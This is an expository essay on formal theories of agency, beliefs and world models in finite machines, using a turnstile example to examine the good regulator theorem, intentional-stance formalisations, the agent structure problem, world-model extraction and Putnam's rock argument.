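Beliefs can be sets of possibilities instead of probabilities, and a finite machine can handle sets more easily. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. Its title refers to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Virgo and colleagues, the original proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Researchers have also built many simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model.

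The new theorem concerns a deterministic agent and a deterministic environment that interact in a loop. An observer chooses a *good set* of joint states, those in which things are as they should be. The agent is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set*, a non-empty set of good joint states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then say that an agent in a given state believes the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the regulating set.

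Suppose a visitor comes to the turnstile, pays and goes through, and a fare dodger then arrives who pushes at every step and never pays. The environment has four states: the first visitor has not yet paid, the first visitor has paid, the dodger is outside, or the dodger is inside. The good set contains every joint state except those with the dodger inside. From Locked with the visitor yet to pay, the pair moves to Unlocked with the visitor paid, then to Locked with the dodger outside, where it stays. These three joint states form a regulating set, and they give the turnstile two beliefs:

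- in Locked, the person outside has not paid, and may be the first visitor or the dodger
- in Unlocked, the first visitor has paid

According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when beliefs obtained in this way change consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The main step of the proof starts with the environment in a state that the agent considers possible. The joint state is then in the regulating set. The next joint state is also in the set, so the environment's new state is among those the agent now considers possible.

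The definition allows the agent to forget, so a belief may include possibilities that the evidence has ruled out, though it can't omit any that remain open. For example, once the first visitor has gone through, only the dodger can be outside, but the belief for Locked still includes a first visitor who has yet to pay. Biehl and Virgo's definition does not allow this, and allowing it is one reason so few states are enough here.

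An observer can also choose a larger regulating set. If we add Locked when the visitor has paid and Unlocked when the visitor hasn't yet paid, the dodger still never gets in. But the belief for Unlocked is now only that the person outside isn't the dodger, and the belief for Locked rules out only a dodger inside. The turnstile's beliefs therefore depend on the set we pick, even when its goal and surroundings stay the same.

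Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has one state and holds the door open by being there. Under the theorem, it believes that the world is somewhere in its regulating set, and this belief never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The turnstile lies between the two because its belief changes, but only between two sets. The theorem answers the objection that some robots work without models by lowering the standard for what counts as having a model. It doesn't show how to separate the trivial part of an interpretation from the rest, and Virgo and colleagues do not claim that a designer must begin by building a model.

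### Interpreting outward behaviour alone

These interpretations assign beliefs to internal states, but McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, use only a system's outward behaviour, which they call a transducer. A transducer gives a probability to each possible next output. For each output and the input that comes with it, it also gives another transducer that describes the behaviour from then on. The exact definition is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). The turnstile with the useless Overpaid state and the ordinary turnstile are the same transducer because they behave identically.

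To describe such a system as an agent, an observer pairs it with an imagined environment that also sends a success signal, which the system never receives. The system's behaviour is optimal if no other behaviour gives a higher chance that success will occur at least once. In that case, the observer may say that the system believes it is in that environment and aims for that success.

One result is that every system has at least one interpretation. In an environment where success is impossible, all behaviours do equally well, so all are optimal, though this description is trivial.

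A better description would make only one behaviour optimal. McGregor and colleagues show that such a description exists for a behaviour exactly when that behaviour is deterministic. A random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones, so if it is optimal, they are too, and it is not the only optimal behaviour.

For the other direction, we need an environment in which only the given behaviour is optimal. For the turnstile, we can let coins and pushes arrive at random with equal probability. The turnstile succeeds with probability ½ at each step as long as it has followed its table, and has no further chance of success after its first departure. A turnstile that always follows the table will eventually succeed, but one that first departs from it at step *n* has a ½ⁿ chance of never succeeding, because that is the chance that it had not already succeeded. The turnstile's exact behaviour therefore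 follows from the belief that any departure from the table would end its chance of success.

Another result is that if a behaviour is optimal for an environment now, then after the next input and output it will be optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update, which describes how beliefs change, resembles Bayes' theorem but adds the assumption that success has not yet come. Suppose the first step brings success with probability 0.9, but the system can't tell whether it did. If it did, only action A would bring a second success, and if it didn't, only action B would bring a first. Success has to occur only once, so the system should choose B, which gives a total chance of 1, while A gives 0.9. It should therefore act as if the first step had failed, even though ordinary updating gives that case a probability of only 0.1. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering",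 since what the system should assume depends partly on its goal. They also show that we can avoid it by rewriting the environment so that success never comes twice.

These results can fail when a system has limited memory. McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from decision theory. In a simple form, a driver must leave a motorway at the second exit but can't tell the exits apart or remember having passed one. A driver who always turns off leaves too early, and one who never does misses both exits. One who drives on with probability *p* at each exit succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at ¼ when *p* = ½. The best behaviour for a machine with one state is therefore random, and no interpretation of it updates by value-laden filtering. A machine with a second state to record passing the first exit would succeed every time.

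McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework omits Dennett's important point that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework determines which beliefs and goals an observer can consistently attribute to a system, but not which attributions are natural or worth making. For example, they doubt that it would ever help to explain a real agent's behavior by saying that the agent believes it must do exactly what it does. They suspect that studying agents with limited memory or computing power will better show which attributions are useful.

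The framework also can't distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but the imagined environment is the same for both beliefs.

### Agents and devices

The second of these papers questions whether behaviour can ever separate agents from other systems, and names Orseau and colleagues as researchers who try to do so. Their method turns Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. A *device* description states how outputs depend on inputs. An *agent* description states a goal, and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. Given a record of behaviour, let *D* be the probability of that record averaged over many device descriptions, and *G* its probability averaged over many agent descriptions. If the two kinds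 start out equally likely, then:

*P*(agent) = *G* ÷ (*G* + *D*)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depends on the last move and the contents of the square ahead. The agent descriptions have four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each record's probability under both kinds of description. Lower values are better, and each point lower means the probability is about 2.7 times as high.

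| Behaviour of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

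The method classifies the triangle as an agent in the third, fourth and fifth cases. The fifth result depends on Orseau and colleagues allowing the agent's goal to change along the way. Without this allowance, the cost as an agent would have been 92.14, and the method would have classified the triangle as a device.

The turnstile shows how much depends on such choices. Suppose it receives ten coins and ten pushes in random order, and sends "free" after every coin and "hold" after every push. Under the formula that Orseau and colleagues use for their grid, a device description with a separate unknown error rate for each kind of input gives this record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. An agent description with the goal of admitting only people who have paid has a single unknown error rate and gives the record a probability of 1/21. An observer who considers three goals equally likely divides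 this by three and gets 1/63, if the other two goals fit badly. The probability that the turnstile is an agent is then 0.66. An observer with ten goals in mind gets 1/210 and a probability of 0.37. After a hundred coins and a hundred pushes with the same pattern of responses, the second observer's probability rises to 0.84, because the device description has two unknown error rates and the agent description has only one.

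The disagreement is consistent with Orseau and colleagues' view that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. For a more general version, they suggest giving shorter descriptions more weight. This answers part of the challenge from McGregor and colleagues. The goal of doing exactly what the table requires takes at least as long to state as the table, so it would get no more weight than the device description.

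But length alone can favor an agent description over a device description by at most a fixed amount. Adding a general program that works out the best action for a goal turns any agent description into a device description, and that program has a fixed length. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also counting the time a description takes to compute.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this method. The first is that if a system has only a few possible behaviours, each already has a very short description, and a goal can't make it shorter. This applies to the turnstile, whose two states and two outputs allow only four output rules. The second is that the method considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but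 only by accident.

"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it is not an agent.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The experimenter then makes the cheese more likely to be on the left and runs enough trials for the mouse to learn of the change. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its choice depends on where its actions lead.

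Two more experiments show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it also stops adapting to where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change.

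We can test the turnstile by reversing the wiring of the latch, so that "free" locks the arms and "hold" releases them. The turnstile still sends "free" after a coin, so it now shuts out everyone who pays. It does not adapt, so it is not an agent by this definition. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat whose heater has been converted to cool the room.

Kenton and colleagues add that a system that is not an agent by itself can be one when considered together with the process that created it. A thermostat together with its creation process is an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the converted heater. The same is true of the turnstile and its designers. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy,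 because the policy no longer changes once training stops.

A machine with a fixed table can still adapt, however. If we swap the penalty probabilities of the two actions open to Tsetlin's four-state automaton, it comes to favour the other action without a designer's help. If both actions were penalised equally often, it would divide its time evenly between them however common the penalties were, so it adapts only when its choice affects how often it is penalised. It therefore meets the definition, although it still occasionally tries the worse action and so lacks the perfect response that the proof assumes. Versions with more states adapt more slowly, so an experimenter who stopped watching too soon would put them in the same class as the turnstile.

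## Same behaviour, different workings

Kenton and colleagues test for agency by changing a system's surroundings and seeing whether it adapts, so they don't need to examine its internal workings. This is enough if agency depends only on what a machine does. If it also depends on how the machine does it, two machines could respond alike to every input even though only one of them is an agent. To decide between these views, we need to define carefully what it means for two machines to behave alike.

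### Two drinks machines that allow the same sequences

The computer scientist Robin Milner compared two drinks machines that take a coin and then serve tea or coffee. In the free-choice machine, both buttons work after a coin. The fixed-drink machine is nondeterministic, and settles which button will work at the moment the coin drops:

| Machine | State | Coin | Tea button | Coffee button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
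| Free-choice | Idle | go to Ready | dead | dead |
| | Ready | refused | tea; go to Idle | coffee; go to Idle |
| Fixed-drink | Idle | go to Tea-only or Coffee-only | dead | dead |
| | Tea-only | refused | tea; go to Idle | dead |
| | Coffee-only | refused | dead | coffee; go to Idle |

Both machines allow the same sequences of coin, tea and coffee, so someone reading a sales log such as "coin, tea, coin, coffee" could not tell which machine produced it. But a customer who wants coffee would notice the difference, because the fixed-drink machine sometimes takes the coin and then offers only tea.

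Milner and David Park developed a stricter comparison, called bisimulation, around 1980. It pairs the states of one machine with states of the other. The pairing is a bisimulation if, whenever it pairs *p* with *q*:

- for every event that can take *p* to a state *p*′, the same event can take *q* to some state *q*′ that the pairing matches with *p*′
- the same is true with *p* and *q* exchanged

Two machines are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs their start states.

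Suppose we pair the two Idle states. A coin can take the fixed-drink machine to Tea-only. The free-choice machine can match this move only by going to Ready, so we have to pair Tea-only with Ready. But Ready allows coffee and Tea-only does not, so the machines are not bisimilar. The free-choice machine can match every move of the fixed-drink machine, but not the other way round.

Bisimulation can also distinguish machines that customers couldn't tell apart by using them. Suppose two machines each drop a cup after the coin goes in, then offer only one drink. The first machine chooses the drink when the coin goes in, and the second chooses when the cup drops. The customer sees the same thing with both: a coin goes in, a cup comes out and one button works. The machines aren't bisimilar, because between the coin and the cup only the second could still offer either drink. A customer could detect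 this only by copying the machine at that point and running both copies. If the copies ever served different drinks, the machine had not yet chosen the drink when it was copied.

These complications don't arise in deterministic machines, because each history leads to a single state. Two deterministic machines that give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs are therefore always bisimilar, and merging redundant states reduces both to the same smallest machine. Any difference between them lies in their redundant states or their hardware.

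### Block's lookup-table machine

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that such a difference can matter. He defines psychologism as the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to every possible input even though only one of them is intelligent.

Block imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length and kept those in which one side's contributions are sensible. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line. It might discuss politics or the judge's childhood convincingly, but it only searches a list. Block concludes that the machine is not intelligent, and that the intelligence in its replies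 belongs to its programmers.

Block's machine is a finite-state machine with a separate state for each point in each conversation, and it never enters the same state twice. We could build a turnstile the same way. To handle any sequence of 20 coins and pushes, it would need a state for every history of up to 19 inputs, or 1,048,575 states. For those 20 inputs, it would behave exactly like the ordinary two-state turnstile. The two-state machine treats all histories that end in a coin alike, whereas the large one stores a separate answer for each. Block's machine likewise makes no use of what different conversations have in common, and this seems to be what it is missing.

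One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Even if the judge could type only one of two sentences each minute, an hour's conversation would need more than 10¹⁸ stored replies, and a realistic choice of sentences would require far more. This doesn't refute Block, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a counterexample to that claim only has to be possible. But we can learn little from his example about any machine we might meet. A machine of ordinary size that talked sensibly for an hour would have to produce its replies in a way that needed far less storage.

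Others reply that the machine does lack intelligence, but because of its linguistic behaviour and not its internal processes. If a man courts someone with lines of poetry that a friend whispers to him, we don't credit him with the poetry, because he is only repeating it. Block's machine similarly repeats what its programmers told it to say. But we have to know about the friend to know that the man is repeating his lines, since the words would be the same if he had composed them. Accepting this reply therefore seems to mean giving up the claim that what a system says and would say is enough for intelligence, even if the deciding fact is where the words came from and not the processing inside.

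### The agent structure problem

Researchers in agent foundations ask a similar question about agency. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* presents the "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure, and traces the idea within the field to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant.

A longer version of the conjecture allows the structure to lie in the system, in its causal history or in the process that selected it. A giant lookup table is then not an immediate counterexample, because finding a good one may require something with the structure of an agent, such as Block's programmers. A wasp that always responds to the same stimulus with the same routine could count as part of a larger agent that includes evolution. This version is easier to defend, but we can infer less from it about the machine itself.

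In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) wants to show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. He defines a search process as a separate part of the system that takes in a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. This part must affect the rest of the system only through the problems it takes in and the plans it returns.

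Wentworth does not count proofs that a system merely behaves *as if* it had these parts. That excludes most methods that describe a machine only by its outward behaviour, since they would give the same description of the ordinary turnstile and the one with a million states.

In the comments on the post, the researcher Alex Flint raised the difficulty that a virus spreading through a population makes a great many people cough without having a world model or a plan. Adam Jermyn answered that a virus that doesn't evolve is not robust, because immune systems and vaccines catch up with it, while one that does evolve involves natural selection. Neither is sure whether natural selection has a model and a plan.

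Flint's other difficulty is that good behaviour doesn't guarantee a clean separation between an agent's world model and its planning. One agent might first work out which models of the world fit its evidence and then improve a plan by small steps. Another might repeatedly sample some models, weight each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjust the plan a little for each. The second agent never stores an overall view of the world, but Flint expects it to reach the same plan in the end, usually with more computation. He suggests that the most efficient version might have to separate the two parts, which would be an interesting theorem if someone could prove it.

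Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, adds a third part to the structure, a representation of the agent's values. The planning part proposes actions, the world model predicts their results, and the values determine which result the agent prefers. He calls anything that might or might not have this structure a policy, and considers how well each policy performs across a class of environments. The class has to be varied. If it contained only mazes without loops, a policy that keeps to the left-hand wall would always get out, even though that rule doesn't look much like an agent.

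Lookup tables are the obvious problem, because a table could copy any successful policy. Altair suggests two ways to exclude them. One is to limit the length of a policy's description, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations and the number of rows grows exponentially with time. The other is to require the policy to keep performing well in a larger class of environments, where a table would lack the necessary rows.

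He hopes for a theorem that gives the minimum agent structure a policy must have, based on its length, running time and performance. For now he calls the problem an idea, not yet a conjecture, because most of its terms are undefined. A disproof would interest him just as much. According to Dovetail, it would mean that some AI systems could perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and so might be less dangerous.

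### A finite table in a growing environment

Winter Cross, a mathematician who works with Dovetail, takes up the suggestion about larger environments in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026). The result concerns a sequence of finite environments, each of which contains all the states and transitions of the one before. Each environment also has a finite set of goals, which includes all the earlier ones. A starting state together with a goal is an initial condition. If *C*ₙ is the set of initial conditions in the *n*th environment, a policy's performance there is the sum of its chances of success:

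Perfₙ(π) = Σ P(success | *c*, π), over all *c* in *C*ₙ

Cross calls one policy more robust than another if its performance grows faster as *n* increases. A default policy takes the same action whatever happens. A lookup table policy lists actions for finitely many inputs and takes a default action *d* for every other input. Each input is a history together with a goal.

The bound on lookup tables has a short proof:

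1. The table lists finitely many inputs, so only finitely many initial conditions appear in it. Let *k* be their number.
2. An initial condition stays the same throughout an attempt. If it isn't in the table at the start, the policy will never find its input there, and will take action *d* at every step.
3. On the initial conditions in the table, the policy can't succeed more than *k* times in total. On all others, it does exactly as well as the default policy.

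Therefore Perfₙ(table) ≤ *k* + Perfₙ(*d*), where *k* does not depend on *n*. Even in the long run, a lookup table outperforms its default action by at most a fixed amount. If a policy is more robust than every default policy, it is not a lookup table.

This inequality supports a stronger conclusion than Cross draws from it. Suppose the *n*th environment has *n* rooms, half with doors that open to the left and half to the right, and the goal in each room is to open the door. "Always push left" succeeds in *n*/2 rooms, and a policy that reads a sign on the door succeeds in all *n*. Cross ignores constant factors when comparing growth, so the two policies count as equally robust and the theorem doesn't apply to the sign reader. But the sign reader's lead of *n*/2 eventually exceeds any fixed *k*, so by the inequality it can't be a lookup table.

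The assumption that the environment grows is essential, because in a single finite environment a large enough table can come as close to perfect performance as we like, and no performance standard would exclude it. Block's machine would fail Cross's test if conversations kept getting longer, but it only has to handle an hour of conversation.

### One loop or two

So far the argument doesn't depend on how the policy works inside. Cross now assumes that a finite-state machine implements the policy. The machine reads the whole history and goal as a string of symbols. It works like a Moore machine, except that only the output of the state in which it stops counts as the policy's action.

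If only one action had infinitely many inputs, the policy would be a lookup table with that action as its default. So a policy that is not a lookup table has at least two actions with infinitely many inputs each. This part of the argument is correct, since there are only finitely many actions. Cross then argues that each of these two actions must have its own loop in the machine, and that the loops are distinct because their states have different actions.

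This last step is mistaken. A finite machine that sends infinitely many strings to an action must have a loop somewhere on the way to that action, but the loop may serve other actions too. Here is a machine in which two actions share one:

| State | Action | Next state after any symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | *a* | Odd |
| Odd | *b* | Even |

Every input string of even length leads to state *a* and every one of odd length leads to state *b*, so infinitely many strings lead to each state. The machine's only loop runs through both states.

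Such a machine can also meet the theorem's condition. Suppose the *n*th environment has *n* starting rooms, and the goal in each is to do *a* and then *b*. We encode histories so that the string has even length at the agent's first choice and odd length at its second. The two-state machine, which has one loop rather than two, succeeds from all *n* rooms. Every default policy fails from all of them, so the machine is more robust than any default.

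The two actions need not be on a loop at all:

| State | Action | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (start) | *c* | Wait | Fork |
| Fork | *c* | Left | Right |
| Left | *a* | End | End |
| Right | *b* | End | End |
| End | *c* | End | End |

Any number of 0s followed by 10 leads to *a*, and any number of 0s followed by 11 leads to *b*. The machine passes through Left and Right at most once, but the loop at Wait lets infinitely many inputs lead to each action.

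We can still draw the weaker conclusion that, after we delete unreachable states and merge redundant ones, the machine must have a loop other than a single default state that it never leaves. If that were its only loop, every sufficiently long string would end in the default state. All but finitely many inputs would then get the default action, and the policy would be a lookup table after all. We merge redundant states because a lookup table could otherwise have two default states that alternate forever, which would add a loop without changing what the machine does.

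A machine's performance can show that its structure contains a kind of loop that lookup tables lack, but many simple machines have such a loop. Infinitely many histories lead to each output of the turnstile's Moore version, so it has one too. Having the loop therefore doesn't distinguish an agent from a turnstile.

Cross describes the loops as a long way from what we would need to call a policy an agent. They show only that the policy uses patterns shared by different inputs. The bound also excludes little in some environments, because a default policy does very well there. Cross says a similar result holds for machines with a stack, and proposes extending the work to Turing machines or adding assumptions about the environment that would force a policy to contain a world model, a search process or a representation of values. The environments also do not meet Wentworth's standards, because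 he does not accept solutions that assume a world with no hidden state.

### Extracting a world model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied one of these parts, the world model, which they define as an approximation to the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. *General agents contain world models* proves that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can work out such a model of the agent's environment from its choices.

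Their agent is a policy that takes a goal and a history as input. Goals can have several steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and can include alternatives joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the largest number of steps in any alternative. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The environment is finite and fully visible to the agent, its transition probabilities don't change, and every state can be reached from every other.

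The method asks the agent to choose between two bets. Let the environment be the turnstile with a worn latch, which releases its arms for nine coins out of ten, and let the agent be a visitor who can insert coins and push. The visitor has to insert ten coins, each time starting from Locked, and can win in either of two ways:

- start by pressing a left-hand button, and have the arms release at most *r* times
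- start by pressing a right-hand button, and have the arms release more than *r* times

We repeat the question for different values of *r*. With *r* = 8, the chance of more than eight releases is about 0.74, so an optimal visitor presses the right-hand button. With *r* = 9, the chance of at most nine is about 0.65, so the visitor presses the left-hand button. An optimal visitor switches buttons between *r* = 8 and *r* = 9 only if the latch works with a probability between about 0.84 and 0.93. Bets on 100 coins would narrow this range to between about 0.894 and 0.904. We can therefore estimate the latch's reliability from the visitor's choices alone.

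For agents that are less than optimal, the switch may come slightly early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate *P̂* still satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *P* = 0.9, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045. Even with a failure rate of 0.5, the error is at most 0.06. The relative error can be large for rare events, so an agent may know little about transitions that almost never happen.

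They also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired next state, but not the exact probability. For example, a visitor who only wants the arms to release at the next step will insert a coin whether the latch works 90% or 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random movements through an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using longer records to train more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The models extracted from the agents were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the depth *n* of the goals the agents could handle increased.

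Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to be general must learn a world model. They add that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their method extracts the model from the agent's choices alone, so it would extract exactly the same model from a lookup table that made the same choices. It therefore can't settle the agent structure problem as Wentworth poses it, because he asks for a separate part inside the system.

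The knowledge behind these choices can also be very simple. After pressing a button, the visitor returns to Locked and inserts another coin, whichever bet it has chosen. For this set of bets, a visitor that stored the rule "press right up to 8 and left from 9" would do as well as one that calculated probabilities. The number 9 carries information about the latch, but few people would call it a model of a turnstile. An agent that could handle every goal of a given depth would need many such rules, and at some point storing the probabilities and calculating from them would take less space.

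*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below ½. At ½ the method can fail, because an agent that picks between the two bets by coin toss meets the standard without revealing anything. The paper also drops the requirement that the agent see which state it is in. This seems paradoxical, since even an agent that receives the same observation everywhere would have to "know" the environment's probabilities.

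This is because the bets have no time limit. An agent can make its first choice and then move at random, and it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as the bet requires. It may win without being able to tell that it has won. Cifuentes notes that if we state goals in terms of what the agent can observe, an optimal agent may not need to know the probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false. Whether the theorem holds therefore depends on which goals an agent must achieve to count as general.

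*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent that does well on average at certain families of prediction tasks must have an internal state that carries predictive information. Here too, the agent may act at random and may see only part of its environment. The two-state turnstile failed to meet a similar requirement when its Unlocked state had to represent two different probabilities. Nayebi's result establishes what the states must distinguish, but many mechanisms could make the same distinctions.

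### Animats with and without feedback

The neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis compares mechanisms directly in simulated creatures called animats. In her 2014 study with colleagues, each animat had two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements between them, all simple logic gates that were either on or off. Blocks of different sizes fell towards the animat, which could move left or right and had to catch some sizes and avoid others. Over many generations, simulated mutation and selection changed the gates and their connections, and favoured animats that caught or avoided more blocks correctly.

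Her later essay *A Tale of Two Animats* compares two of the resulting networks, which evolved in the same environment and were equally fit. In one, signals run only forwards, from sensors through hidden elements to motors, while in the other some elements affect one another in both directions. Both process information about the blocks, but Albantakis distinguishes them with measures from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that examines how the parts of a system constrain one another. Its main measure, Φ, is the amount by which a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts taken separately. A purely feedforward network has a Φ of zero because we can divide it at a point where no signals flow back.

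She concludes that only the network with feedback is a causally autonomous whole, and that to decide whether goals mean anything to a system, we should ask what it is rather than what it does. But equal fitness is a weaker condition than identical behaviour, because two animats could catch the same blocks by different movements. The turnstile is a clearer example of identical behaviour. If every input is either a coin or a push, one circuit can record whether the last input was a coin. Another can have an element that a coin switches on and a feedback line keeps on until a push. Both circuits have the same machine table, and the feedback line never changes what the second one does.

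Φ therefore measures a property of the circuit that the table leaves out. The example can't show that this property is necessary for having goals, because the two circuits would give the same results on every behavioural test. People who accept integrated information theory have a reason to treat the circuits differently, but others will see them as two ways of building the same turnstile.

Some behaviour requires feedback. A network in which signals only run forwards can respond only to a fixed number of recent inputs, because older signals have already passed through it. That is enough for the turnstile but not for the two-state drinks machine, whose response to a nickel can depend on any number of earlier nickels. The 2014 study found a related tendency among the animats, whose integrated information increased more in environments that required memory for a sequence of events. A network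 with only four hidden elements has little room to store each recent input separately, but feedback lets it reuse the same elements.

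## How much of the description the observer supplies

Two turnstile circuits with different wiring can have the same machine table, because the table records only inputs, outputs and transitions between states. This is an advantage for anyone who suspects that our ideas about agency are really ideas about human beings. But it also leaves much for the observer to decide, including which physical conditions count as states and where the machine ends and its surroundings begin.

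### A table that mentions no people

The drinks machine's table defines its states only by how they relate to each other, to the coins and to the Cokes. Block points out that the machine could even have parts all over the world that communicate by radio.

This suggests an argument that machine models avoid human-centred assumptions:

1. A machine table uses only input, output and logical terms.
2. Anything with the right transitions therefore satisfies the table, however little it resembles a person.
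3. So if we define a notion on tables, we can apply it to a thing without assuming that the thing is like us.

The argument works well for the 1969 definition of "can", which depends only on what would follow from signals on an output line, but less well for "desire" and "belief". No table contains these words, so someone has to choose the pattern of transitions they stand for. Machine functionalists take that pattern from a psychological theory, usually one about people. The input terms can also reflect human interests. A coin slot responds to size, weight and metal, but when we call the input "nickel" we group discs by what they are worth to us.

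In a draft article for general readers, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy gives a reason to apply mental words even to systems as simple as a turnstile. He compares excluding the simplest cases to starting the number system with two, on the grounds that we don't need zero if there is nothing to count, or one if there is only one thing. Mathematicians found that the number system makes the most sense as a logical system when it includes zero and one.

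McCarthy's easy case is an electric blanket whose instructions warned customers not to put the control on a radiator, where it would "think" the whole room was hot and leave the bed too cold. He considers this use of "think" correct. In his view, the control has at most the same three beliefs as the thermostat in his earlier example, and none about itself.

The comparison with numbers supports him only if including the simplest cases makes the theory better. Zero makes arithmetic simpler, since without it 5 − 5 has no answer. But mathematicians also leave out simple cases when that helps. They don't count 1 as a prime number, because 6 could then be factored as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and no number would have a unique factorisation. The good regulator theorem is like arithmetic, because excluding the doorstop would require an extra condition that the proof doesn't need. Bennett's unity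 condition is more like the definition of a prime, because its purpose is to separate animals that have goals from devices like thermostats.

McCarthy also thinks the sentence "The dog wants to go out" is useful partly because it corresponds in an informative way to similar statements about people. So even if the table is neutral, part of the value of a mental word like "wants" comes from the comparison with us.

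### Putnam's rock

The argument assumes that a physical thing either has the right transitions or lacks them. Philosophers use the word "implementation" for the relation between a physical thing and the abstract machine it runs.

Putnam, who proposed machine functionalism in the 1960s, later argued that this relation is far too easy to satisfy. *What is a physical realization* (Giunti, 2017) quotes the theorem from Putnam's 1988 book *Representation and Reality*: "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock.

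Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, beginning with machines that have no inputs. Suppose a traffic light alternates between Stop and Go every minute, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice, because changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings affect it.
2. Let *s*₁ be the set of all the conditions the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. By step 1, these sets do not overlap.
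3. Let the rock be in state *a* whenever its condition is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever its condition is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. Map *a* to Stop and *b* to Go. The rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, which matches the light's seven minutes exactly.

We can group the sets differently to match any other machine without inputs, so the same rock would implement every such machine. If running the right machine were enough for a mind, the rock would have a mind. Putnam concluded that functionalism can't be a foundation for a theory of the mind.

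An obvious response is that *a* is an arbitrary collection of conditions rather than a real state. Chalmers doesn't rely on this response because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) does pursue such a distinction, looking for an algorithm that identifies which automaton a physical system "naturally" implements, with an emphasis on practical uses of the system for computing.

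### Transitions that would have occurred

Chalmers objects that a machine table tells us what *would* happen in each state, and Putnam's construction covers only what did happen.

The rock's transitions are unreliable. If someone had kicked it at 12:03, it might have entered a condition that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam argued that a being with unlimited mathematical ability could work out from the rock's condition in one minute that it would be in the right state in the next. But this being would also need to know how the surroundings would affect the rock during that minute. A working traffic light, by contrast, changes from Stop to Go regardless of most of what happens in the street.

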